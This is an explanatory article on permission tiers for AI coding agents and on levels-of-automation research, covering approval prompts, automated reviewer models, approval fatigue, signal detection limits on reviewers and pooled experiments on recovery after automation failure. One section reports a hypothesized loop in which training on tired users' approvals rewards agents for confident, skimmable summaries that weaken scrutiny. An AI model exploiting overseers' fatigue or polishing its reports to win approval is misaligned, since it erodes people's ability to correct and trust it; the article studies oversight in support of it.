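# Permission tiers for AI agents and the evidence from levels-of-automation research

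## What permission tiers and levels of automation are

A permission tier is a class of actions by an artificial intelligence (AI) agent that fall under the same rule. The rule may let the agent act alone, require a person's approval first, or forbid the action. Companies use these tiers because agents run commands, edit files, send messages and change records, and mistakes can be hard to undo. Engineers who automated aircraft, industrial plants and undersea vehicles faced the same problem in the 1970s. They used the term "level of automation" for how much of a task the machine does and how much say the person keeps. In the roughly fifty years since, much of the research on levels of automation has studied pilots and plant operators, whose jobs look much like supervising an AI agent.

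### How an agent acts, and where a person can step in

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model receives a request and a list of tools, such as a command line, a file editor or an email account. It cannot operate these tools directly, so it writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives the details, such as which command to run or where to send a file. An ordinary program reads the call, carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next call. One request can lead to hundreds of calls.

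The model's text can affect the world only through that program, so the program applies the permission rules. Before carrying out a call, it can show the user a permission prompt, a request to approve or deny that one call. To avoid answering the same prompt repeatedly, a user can write an allow rule, which lets a kind of call run without a prompt. A deny rule blocks a kind of call outright.

A permission mode bundles these choices into one setting for a whole session. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes six of them:

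- Manual mode asks before most calls that edit files, run commands or reach the network.
- The acceptEdits mode lets file edits and common file commands in the working folder through without a prompt.
- Plan mode lets the agent read and explore, and normally holds back edits until the user approves a written plan.
- Auto mode replaces routine prompts with an automated reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks calls in the person's place.
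- The dontAsk mode denies any call that would otherwise raise a prompt, which suits scripts that run with nobody watching.
- The bypassPermissions mode lets nearly everything run.

Deny rules hold in all six permission modes. Allow rules have no effect in bypassPermissions mode because Anthropic's kit for building agents applies the mode before it checks the allow rules. Interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code used to start in Manual mode but now start in auto mode, so by default another model does much of the checking that a person used to do.

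A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs, such as which network addresses, whereas the permission mode determines whether the agent has to ask first. The distinction matters for oversight because a sandbox, unlike a permission prompt, works the same whether or not anyone is paying attention.

Other companies divide the tiers a little differently. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, sorts actions by impact and reversibility into "autonomous", "notify" and "approve". In the middle tier, the action goes ahead and the operator receives a notification. An automated filter removes actions that break a fixed policy before they reach human reviewers, so the guidance also has a forbidden class, though not as a separate tier.

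### Ten levels, four stages

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank did not think that anyone could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such work. They wanted a way to describe the arrangements in between, where a computer helps and a person still plans and decides. Their table ran to three pages. Most readers know only a condensed version, which comes to this:

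| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and does everything without help |
| 2 | The computer sets out all the options |
| 3 | The computer cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
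| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts with no part for the person |

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the short version leaves out a good deal. The original broke each level into functions: request options, get options, select an action, approve it, start it, and tell the other party what happened. It listed the person's functions in one column and the computer's in another, with arrows showing which function had to wait for which. At level 1 the person gets the options, selects and starts. By level 5 the computer does all three, and the person's main remaining function is approval. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that level 6 is supposed to give the person plenty of time to stop the computer,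 but the table contains no stop function.

In aviation, level 5 is called management by consent, where the machine acts only after a person agrees, and level 6 is called management by exception, where it acts unless a person objects. If the supervisor has left the room and doesn't respond, the machine does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. A permission prompt is almost exactly management by consent.

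In *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter (2000) surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. A survey like this records pilots' preferences but doesn't measure how well they decide when the automation requests their consent.

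In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension, the stage of automation, or the part of the work that the machine takes over. They separated four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, one device alerts staff to abnormal symptoms, another combines the symptoms into a diagnosis, a third recommends a treatment, and an infusion pump delivers it. Each stage can have its own level, so a physician may choose the treatment unaided after a fully automatic diagnosis. The ten levels of 1978 mostly describe the third stage.

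Researchers combine level and stage into a degree of automation. A higher level within the same stage counts as more automation, and so does a later stage at the same level. This ranks systems without measuring how much they differ, and some pairs can't be ranked. For example, one system might diagnose with no human input and do nothing further, while another carries out treatments but needs approval for each. These can't be ranked because the second works at a later stage but a lower level.

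### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role rather than the machine's. It illustrates each of the five roles with the same request, for a research report on generative AI.

An operator plans and does the work, and the agent helps with small tasks such as suggesting search terms. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and sources but may have no direct way to take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, needs a password or reaches a step with serious consequences. For example, the agent might pick the report's format and ask the approver to confirm it. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

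The model and its tools are deliberately the same in all five versions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as how far a developer designs an agent to run without its user, and they argue that the developer can set this separately from capability, meaning how well the agent performs. Claude Code partly supports this argument, because a user can change how often the agent asks for permission with a keyboard shortcut, without changing the model. But Anthropic does not offer auto mode with older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that capability still limits how much independence a careful developer will allow.

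Their proposal for measuring autonomy fits poorly with the claim because it seems to measure capability. A tester would first run the agent alone, then add help from a user round by round until the agent reached a pass mark. The help it needed would determine its level. A strong agent could pass in the first round and be rated fully autonomous, even if its developer had made it ask before every step. It is safer to claim only that capability limits how much autonomy is sensible, and that the developer chooses a point somewhere below that limit.

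### One task at five settings

Suppose a shop asks an agent to clean up its customer database, which holds duplicate customers, leftover test accounts and an old table that may still feed the monthly invoices. The agent has one tool, which runs database commands. Some commands only read data, and others merge or delete records. The shop could run the agent at any of five settings.

| Setting | What happens to a deletion | Level | Stages the agent handles | Nearest user role |
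|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest only | The agent lists candidates; the person writes and runs the command | 2 to 4 | Gathering, analysis, part of selection | Operator |
| Approve each change | The agent writes the command and waits for a yes | 5 | All four, with consent before the last | Approver |
| Approve the plan | The person approves one written plan and the agent runs everything in it | 5 for the plan, 7 or higher for each command | All four, with consent once | Consultant, then observer |
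| Act unless stopped | The agent announces the command, waits ten minutes and runs it unless the person objects | 6 | All four, with a chance to veto | None fits well |
| Act and report | The agent runs the command and sends a list of what it deleted | 7 | All four | Observer |

In every row the agent gathers and analyses the data without help, so the settings differ only in the last two stages. Judged by stage, the largest change is between the first and second rows, where the agent starts to carry out commands itself. The user roles are harder to match to the rows. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give an agent that must consult its user before every action as an example of low autonomy, but the second row's role, approver, is the fourth of five, which suggests a fairly independent agent.

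A bigger difficulty is that the table applies Sheridan and Verplank's scale to whole sessions, which they never intended. Johnson and colleagues recall that the title of the original table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and that Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels. One tool call is about the size of such a step, so Level 5 describes a permission prompt well but not an afternoon's work by an agent.

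In the second setting, the agent may run two hundred reading commands before it proposes its first deletion, and none of them raises a prompt (Claude Code's Manual mode likewise lets read-only commands through). Those commands run at level 7 or 8, while each deletion is at level 5. If the shop has a deny rule against removing whole tables, that action is at level 1, because a person has to do it by hand. Half an hour into the session, the user gets tired of approving merges and writes an allow rule for them, which moves merges from level 5 to level 7. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee's review of research on people working with AI, calls this adaptable automation, in which the person changes the level. In adaptive automation, the system changes it, as when Claude Code's auto mode goes back to prompting the user after its reviewer has blocked several calls.

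An automated reviewer fits the old scale even less well. Anthropic's list of actions that its reviewer blocks by default includes production migrations, which change the structure of a live database, and the deletion of stored resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name. Under that reviewer, an agent on "act and report" would run most of its commands and have some blocked, with no person involved in either outcome. The 1978 table had a column for the person and a column for the computer, but none for a second computer that approves the first one's work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang allow the "user" of an agent to be another AI, which gives the reviewer a role but leaves the person's role unstated.

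How much control an approval gives the user also depends on the size of the step. Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. At the other extreme, a user who approves the clean-up plan agrees to several hundred commands at once. A single tool call can also include many others. In Code Mode, a Claude Code feature, the agent writes a program that makes its own tool calls, and the automated reviewer checks the program once before it runs but does not check the calls inside it.

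Johnson and colleagues doubt that gathering options is a lesser role than choosing among them when the gatherer can also filter the options and the chooser has no independent view of them. If an agent asks for permission to delete 212 test accounts, the prompt comes at the third stage, selecting an action. The agent already judged them to be test accounts at the second stage, analysis, without asking the user.

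The National Academies summarise broader criticisms of these scales, including that they lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of labour, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who have both run many of the experiments, reply that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, let researchers compare different arrangements, and allow the level to change over time. For permission prompts, Kaber and Endsley have the better case, as long as the level is assigned to each action rather than to the agent.

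On that reading, the "approve" tier at AWS and the prompt in Claude Code both put a person at level 5, in the middle of the old scale, for the actions that matter most. Olson and Sarter (2001) studied that position in aviation in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents and respond to the machine's proposals, to see how time pressure, display design and the type of conflict affected the pilots' ability to make informed decisions. The National Academies found that intermediate levels leave people more aware of the situation than full automation does, though usually not aware enough to step in well. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role. Do the failures seen at intermediate levels recur when a person approves an agent's actions?

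## Theories of why people supervise automation badly

People may supervise a machine badly because they have lost the skill to judge its work, have lost track of what it is doing, or are looking at something else. They may also not be shown enough information to tell a bad action from a good one. These causes need different remedies. For example, more practice will not help a reviewer whose permission prompt leaves out the important facts.

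### Skills that fade, and an impossible task

Much of the later theory goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge divided the remaining work into two jobs, watching the automatic system for faults and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

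Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with few actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a novice again, and may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, and the job then demands more skill than usual.

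Knowledge fades in a similar way. People retrieve what they know more easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge thought that operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. People retain little from classroom teaching without practice. The people monitoring plants in 1983 had often run them by hand, and she reported a concern that automated plants depended on skills that later generations would never acquire. A comparable case today is a junior developer who has approved an agent's database commands for two years without having to write one.

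An operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. During that time they formed predictions and decisions they could use later, which they couldn't have gotten from a list of readings. An operator who has to take over immediately must act without that preparation.

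Bainbridge called monitoring an automated system "an impossible task". Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person, considers more factors and applies more exact criteria, so a person can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the work because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should decide which results to accept.

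She had little faith in the usual remedies. Operators who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She mentioned a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made results worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

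Some of these concerns may apply less to agents, because an agent waiting at a permission prompt does nothing while its user thinks, whereas an aircraft keeps moving. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have no time pressure. Her worries about hurried takeovers therefore apply more to an agent that is already damaging a live system than to an ordinary prompt. Checking a proposed action can also be easier than deciding what to do. A shop owner who could not have found 212 test accounts in a customer database can still look up ten of them and see whether they belong to real customers.

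Her paper offers arguments and examples but no new measurements, so its influence is not evidence that she was right. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Out of the loop

Mica Endsley developed the point about the operator's picture of the process into a broader theory of situation awareness, which means knowing a system's current state, what that state means and what will happen next. A supervisor who no longer follows the process well enough to step in is "out of the loop". Drawing on Endsley's work, the National Academies give three causes: people monitor poorly, partly because they trust the machine; the machine gives them poor information about what it is doing; and people engage less with work that a machine does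 for them.

Suppose the agent cleaning up the shop's database asks to delete an old table. To answer well, the user needs to know what the table contains, that the monthly invoices may depend on it, and how deleting it would affect next month's invoices. A prompt that shows only the command and the number of rows gives the user just part of the first of these. A user who had searched the database themselves might have come across the link to the invoices. Because the agent did the searching, the user lacks that knowledge, and reading the prompt carefully won't supply it.

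Endsley concluded that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when they need to. She called this the automation conundrum. She used "more automation" to mean more functions, longer periods of use, higher levels of automation and longer sequences of tasks. A company that moves from a chatbot to an agent usually increases all four.

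The conundrum concerns what happens when the machine fails, not how safe the whole arrangement is. If an agent fails a tenth as often and its supervisor recovers from half as large a share of the failures, the company may still be better off. It is worse off if the remaining failures are the most damaging ones.

### Attention that goes elsewhere

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained it by how people divide their attention. In the studies they reviewed, complacency appeared when people were doing several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention.

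When a person handles manual and automated tasks together, the manual ones soon go wrong if neglected, while the automated ones usually keep running. Checking the automation takes time from the manual work and almost never reveals a problem. A person who directs attention to where it makes a visible difference will therefore check the automation less and less, without deciding to stop.

The National Academies describe a multitasking effect that makes complacency hard to avoid. Companies often automate a task so that people can do something else. Someone who runs three coding agents while answering email is using them as intended, but is also working under the conditions in which complacency appears.

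Relieving the reviewer of other tasks creates a different problem, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's clock experiments, people watched a moving hand for rare irregularities and detected fewer of them as time passed. Bainbridge concluded from these experiments that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display.

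Vigilance can decline in less than half an hour. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which people watch a stream of images, most shown for 800 milliseconds and about one in ten for 1,120. Observers have to pick out the longer ones, and their detection rate drops within three minutes.

A permission prompt is not much like either task. Mackworth's observers had to notice a faint event that nobody pointed out, whereas a prompt stops the agent until the user answers. The user is unlikely to miss the prompt, but after enough harmless ones they may answer without reading, a habit that people who write about agents call approval fatigue.

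*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this fatigue by comparing two systems that escalate an agent's actions to a person for a decision, one five times a day and the other five hundred. The model assumes that each escalation drains the reviewer's limited attention and pushes them towards rubber-stamping. Under this assumption, the busier system can let through a larger number of dangerous actions, and it is safest to escalate fewer than all actions. The model used real scored data but no human reviewers, so it does not measure how fast real people tire.

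### What an ideal reviewer would catch

Skinner and Giesbrecht have a more basic objection to much vigilance research. A falling detection rate could mean that observers have become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or that they have become more reluctant to report targets. In the first case false alarms should rise as detections fall, and in the second both should fall. Classic vigilance tasks produce so few false alarms that researchers often can't tell which has happened.

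Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities and gives a standard for judging reviewers. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives the best possible decision rule for an observer with uncertain evidence. For permission prompts, the rule starts from an evidence ratio. A ratio of 5 means the reviewer would be five times as likely to see this evidence if the request were dangerous as if it were safe.

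A reviewer who denies a request risks a needless stop, and one who approves it risks a missed danger. The ideal reviewer weights each cost by how likely it is, given the evidence, and picks the cheaper option. If correct decisions have a value of zero, this comes to denying the request whenever the evidence ratio exceeds a threshold, β:

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless stop / cost of a missed danger)

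Here p is the share of requests that are dangerous. Rare dangers raise the threshold, and costly misses lower it.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and missing a danger is 100 times as bad as stopping a safe request. The threshold β is then 999 × 1/100, or about 10, so the reviewer should approve a request unless the evidence is at least ten times as likely to appear with a dangerous request as with a safe one.

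The number of dangers this reviewer catches depends on the quality of the evidence, which the theory measures as d′ ("d prime"). In the theory, every request has a score for how dangerous it looks. Scores for safe requests follow a bell curve, and scores for dangerous ones follow the same curve around a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. Landy shows that the ideal cut-off is d′/2 + (ln β)/d′ standard deviations above the average score for safe requests.

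With weak evidence (d′ = 1), the cut-off is 2.8. The average dangerous request scores only 1, so the reviewer catches only the 4% or so that score above the cut-off. With strong evidence (d′ = 3), the cut-off is about 2.3 and the reviewer catches about 77%. The table gives the results for 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, counting each needless stop as 1 and each miss as 100.

| Reviewer | Dangers caught | Safe requests stopped | Requests approved | Total cost |
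|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10,000 |
| Ideal, weak evidence | 4 | about 250 | 99.7% | about 9,900 |
| Ideal, strong evidence | 77 | about 1,170 | 98.8% | about 3,500 |
| Weak evidence, but determined to catch 77 | 77 | about 39,400 | 60% | about 42,000 |

The reviewer in the second row pays perfect attention and makes the best use of the evidence, yet achieves almost nothing. A company that saw the 4% catch rate might conclude that the reviewer was not paying attention. If it told them to be more careful, they would behave like the reviewer in the last row, who stops four in ten safe requests and leaves the company worse off than having no reviewer.

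The approval rates are even less informative. The two ideal reviewers approve 99.7% and 98.8% of requests, even though one catches about twenty times as many dangers as the other. An approval rate near 100% can result from rubber-stamping, poor evidence, or careful review of an agent that is rarely dangerous.

Inattention still fits this account, because a person who skims a prompt gets less evidence from it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which takes the same approach, lists reasons why a supervisor may fail to detect a warning sign. They include problems with the system, such as a poorly designed interface or too little time to look, and with the person, such as lapses of attention, low motivation or a lack of training.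 Any of them could lower d′. To find out which kind is responsible, an experimenter could improve only the prompt, or only the reviewer's training or motivation.

People also set their thresholds imperfectly. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners. Bombs are rare, which favors a high threshold, but missing one could do great harm, which favors a low one. People seem poorly equipped to find the best compromise when targets are this rare. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) adds that people do not easily adapt their thresholds to the costs and benefits in an experiment. If reviewers respond more readily to the rarity of a threat than to the harm it could do, they will approve too much.

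People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that studies consistently trace such misses to a higher threshold for reporting a target, with little change in how well people distinguish targets from non-targets. Professional radiologists and security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

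In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when the experimenter told them whether their answers were right. Without this feedback, the shift shrank or disappeared. In some classification tasks it reversed, and people began to apply the rare label more freely.

When an agent's user approves a safe command, it usually works at once, which confirms the decision, but a dangerous command may cause no visible trouble for weeks. Laboratory observers who get feedback at least find out about their misses, so the agent's user may have even more reason than they do to think that dangers are rare.

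The formula also gives a warning about how to interpret any decline. Keep the strong evidence and the costs from the example, and let the agent become more reliable:

| Dangerous requests | β | Dangers caught | Dangers let through per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 | 93% | 66 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | 77% | 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 49% | 5 |

The ideal reviewer's catch rate falls by almost half while the number of dangers that get through falls by more than 90%. A drop in the catch rate is therefore a sign of complacency only when it is larger than the rarity of danger justifies, and it doesn't prove that safety is declining.

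### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply much of this theory to agents and add the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

In their account, an agent's user has to supervise the agent while doing their own work. Plans, reasoning and tool results arrive faster than anyone can review them, so the user takes shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save effort, but the user spends less time looking for evidence and weighing alternatives. The user's skill at both weakens with disuse, which makes the next review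 worse.

Mitchell and colleagues then describe a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. A tired user approves quickly if the agent's explanation reads well. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make users even less likely to review carefully. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether the action was right. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

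Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns a result for the user to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise actions within a plan that is already running. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and they cite users' reports of flagging attention and a study that measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

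The evidence in that reply is weaker than the argument. The essay writers were not supervising an agent, and users who say they have stopped paying attention may be bored rather than less able. The difference between a search result and a running plan is more convincing, and the research on feedback supports it. People can learn to distrust a search engine because they often see it return useless results, but they can't adapt in the same way to errors they never discover.

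The next objection is that poor oversight comes from poor tools, and that better explanations, reasoning traces and logs would solve it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that users rarely study explanations in detail, that explanations can be wrong or fix the user's opinion too early, and that no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session. These are good reasons to distrust an agent's account of itself, but they apply less to independent evidence, such as a prompt that lists every program still reading the table the agent wants to delete. The objection is stronger here than the reply allows, because in the worked example the reviewer with weak evidence was already paying perfect attention, and only better evidence could have helped.

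The last opposing view is that better-aligned models will make human oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. They also doubt that training on users' preferences can produce such models, because users prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. They note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which they think further weakens human correction. They may be right, but this practice would also weaken their own feedback loop, which depends on human approvals reaching the training process.

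A milder version of the objection doesn't assume perfect alignment, so it is harder to dismiss. In the example, the reviewer with strong evidence saves about 6,500 units of cost when one request in 1,000 is dangerous. At one in 10,000, the same reviewer reads just as many prompts but saves only about 370. If the rate keeps falling, reviewing eventually costs more than it saves, unless the company gives the more reliable agent work where mistakes do more harm, which companies may well do.

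The main claim also has a gap. Much of the evidence concerns people who hand their work to an AI system, and it suggests that they lose practice at that work. Someone who reviews an agent's actions all day loses the same practice but gains practice at reviewing. Bainbridge's argument implies that the loss will eventually hurt the reviewing too, since a reviewer needs to understand the work. Experiments are needed to find out how soon this happens and whether experience at reviewing makes up for it. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that delegating work to an agent erodes some of the knowledge needed to oversee it.

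### Five predictions

These theories lead to five predictions about people who oversee agents.

1. Catch rates fall as the agent grows more reliable. The fall should be smaller where reviewers get no feedback on their decisions, and steeper than the ideal reviewer's where they have other work competing for their attention.

2. Catch rates fall as a session goes on. Vigilance research supports this for continuous watching. For separate prompts the prediction depends on fatigue and habit, so the number of prompts already answered may matter more than the time elapsed.

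3. More automation improves routine results and worsens recovery from failures, most sharply once the machine selects actions. The National Academies call the general pattern the lumberjack effect. A person who has to choose among several actions must understand the situation to do so, whereas a person who approves the machine's choice can get by without understanding it. The claim that the loss is sharpest at this point comes from pooled experiments as well as theory.

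4. Skills of judgement decay before well-practised routines. Bainbridge expected physical skills to deteriorate too, and did not say which would go first. The order is an inference from her view that diagnosis draws on knowledge people must keep using, while a thoroughly learned response needs little thought. A developer might still type the right commands to restore a backup long after losing the ability to work out why the database failed.

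5. A person called in without warning needs time and often acts wrongly at first. Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves at least a quarter of an hour to prepare. If an agent has paused and is waiting for an answer, a similar delay may cost little. If it has been deleting the wrong records and is still running, the person has to act before they understand what has happened, and may stop the wrong process or restore the wrong copy.

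## Experiments on intermediate levels of automation

The third prediction, that more automation improves routine results and worsens recovery from failures, is well suited to laboratory testing. Experimenters give people the same task with different amounts of automation, make the automation fail, and compare how people cope. In the 1990s, such experiments led researchers to hope that an intermediate level of automation would provide most of the benefit and still keep people engaged. A permission prompt is an intermediate level of automation, so the case for using one depends on the same hope.

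### The case for a middle setting

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. After the expert system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from active to passive processing, such as reading a recommended route instead of planning one.

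Endsley and Kaber (1999) compared ten levels of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They defined the levels by splitting a task into four functions (monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) and assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. These levels differ from the ten in Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

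*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) appears to describe the same experiment. Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for boxes that got through. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the computer handed back full manual control at three random times, for a minute each. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the experimenters asked what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next.

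| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Most boxes got through |
| Action support | Person | Person | Both | Among the most boxes processed |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer | Among the most boxes processed, but poor recovery |
| Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer | Among the fewest boxes got through |
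| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Among the fewest boxes got through, but poor recovery |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better understanding of the situation |

No level was best on every measure. Students processed the most boxes when the computer only helped carry out their own choices. When person and computer generated options together, performance was worse than when either did it alone. Students understood the situation better when the computer made or shared the selection, which went against the idea that choosing keeps people informed. Kaber and Endsley attributed the difference to workload, since students who had to devise a strategy and choose every target had less time to look at the screen.

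Batch processing is the most relevant of these levels to agents. Students still made every choice, but they queued boxes for the computer to process. When the computer stopped, these students were slow to regain control, apparently because they had been thinking about later boxes. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 talk, Endsley described people who queued tasks in advance as the most out of the loop. A shop owner who approves a plan of two hundred database commands is in a similar position, because they agreed to every command but are not watching when one goes wrong.

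The experiment was small for the number of levels it compared. Thirty students each did two trials of each kind, which gives 60 trials per kind, or an average of six per level. The task was also a game that students could learn quickly.

Evidence from pilots is more encouraging about requiring a person's consent. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) compared manual control with partial and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified a target, and the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This suggests that they were more alert, but it does not show whether a pilot would have refused to fire at a target that the computer had misidentified.

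### Eighteen experiments pooled

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, to test the lumberjack effect. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) sums up this effect as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, which combines level and stage, and then by result. They treated results as tied when the difference between them was not statistically significant.

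Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It takes every pair of conditions and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. Full agreement gives +1 and full reversal gives −1. Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and only the users of the most automated one do significantly worse after a failure. Two of the three pairs are reversed and the other is a tie, so with the standard correction for ties:

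τ = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.82

Tau measures how consistently results get worse with more automation, not how much worse they are. It would be the same whether those users were one second or one minute slower. In an experiment with two conditions, tau can only be −1, 0 or +1.

The team averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
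|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Main task by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Other tasks while the automation works | 8 | .291 | .042 |
| Other tasks after the automation breaks down | 3 | 0 | not given |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The benefit to routine performance is well supported. The harms to recovery and awareness are less certain, because the evidence comes from fewer experiments and one-tailed tests. The team had predicted the direction of the effects, which is a fair reason to use one-tailed tests, but two-tailed tests would double the p-values to about .06 for recovery and .10 for awareness. Of the nine experiments on recovery, five found that it got worse with more automation, three found roughly no relationship, and one found that it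 improved.

Endsley's two early experiments gave conflicting results. The navigation experiment has a tau of −.837 for both recovery and awareness, among the strongest signs of harm in the set. The ten-level experiment has a tau of .025 for recovery and +.597 for awareness, so its students understood more as automation increased. It is hard to cite both in favor of intermediate levels, because the second shows no general loss for those levels to prevent.

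The pooled results also undermine the idea that an intermediate level of automation is safe. The team found no range in which designers could increase automation without affecting recovery. Each increase seemed to improve routine work but add some risk to recovery, and the team explicitly doubted that medium degrees of automation are best.

### The boundary between analysis and action

The results suggest that the risk jumps between automation that helps people analyse information and automation that helps them select an action. In the six of the 18 experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau rose to .68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for recovery.

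The proposed explanation is the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. People who have been choosing the actions would then remember more that could help them when the machine fails.

An agent working on the shop's database is on the analysis side of the boundary when it reports that "nothing has read this table since March." It crosses to the risky side when it proposes an action, whether it asks "delete this table?" or recommends the deletion and leaves the person to type the command. A permission prompt is therefore on the risky side, even though a person has the final say.

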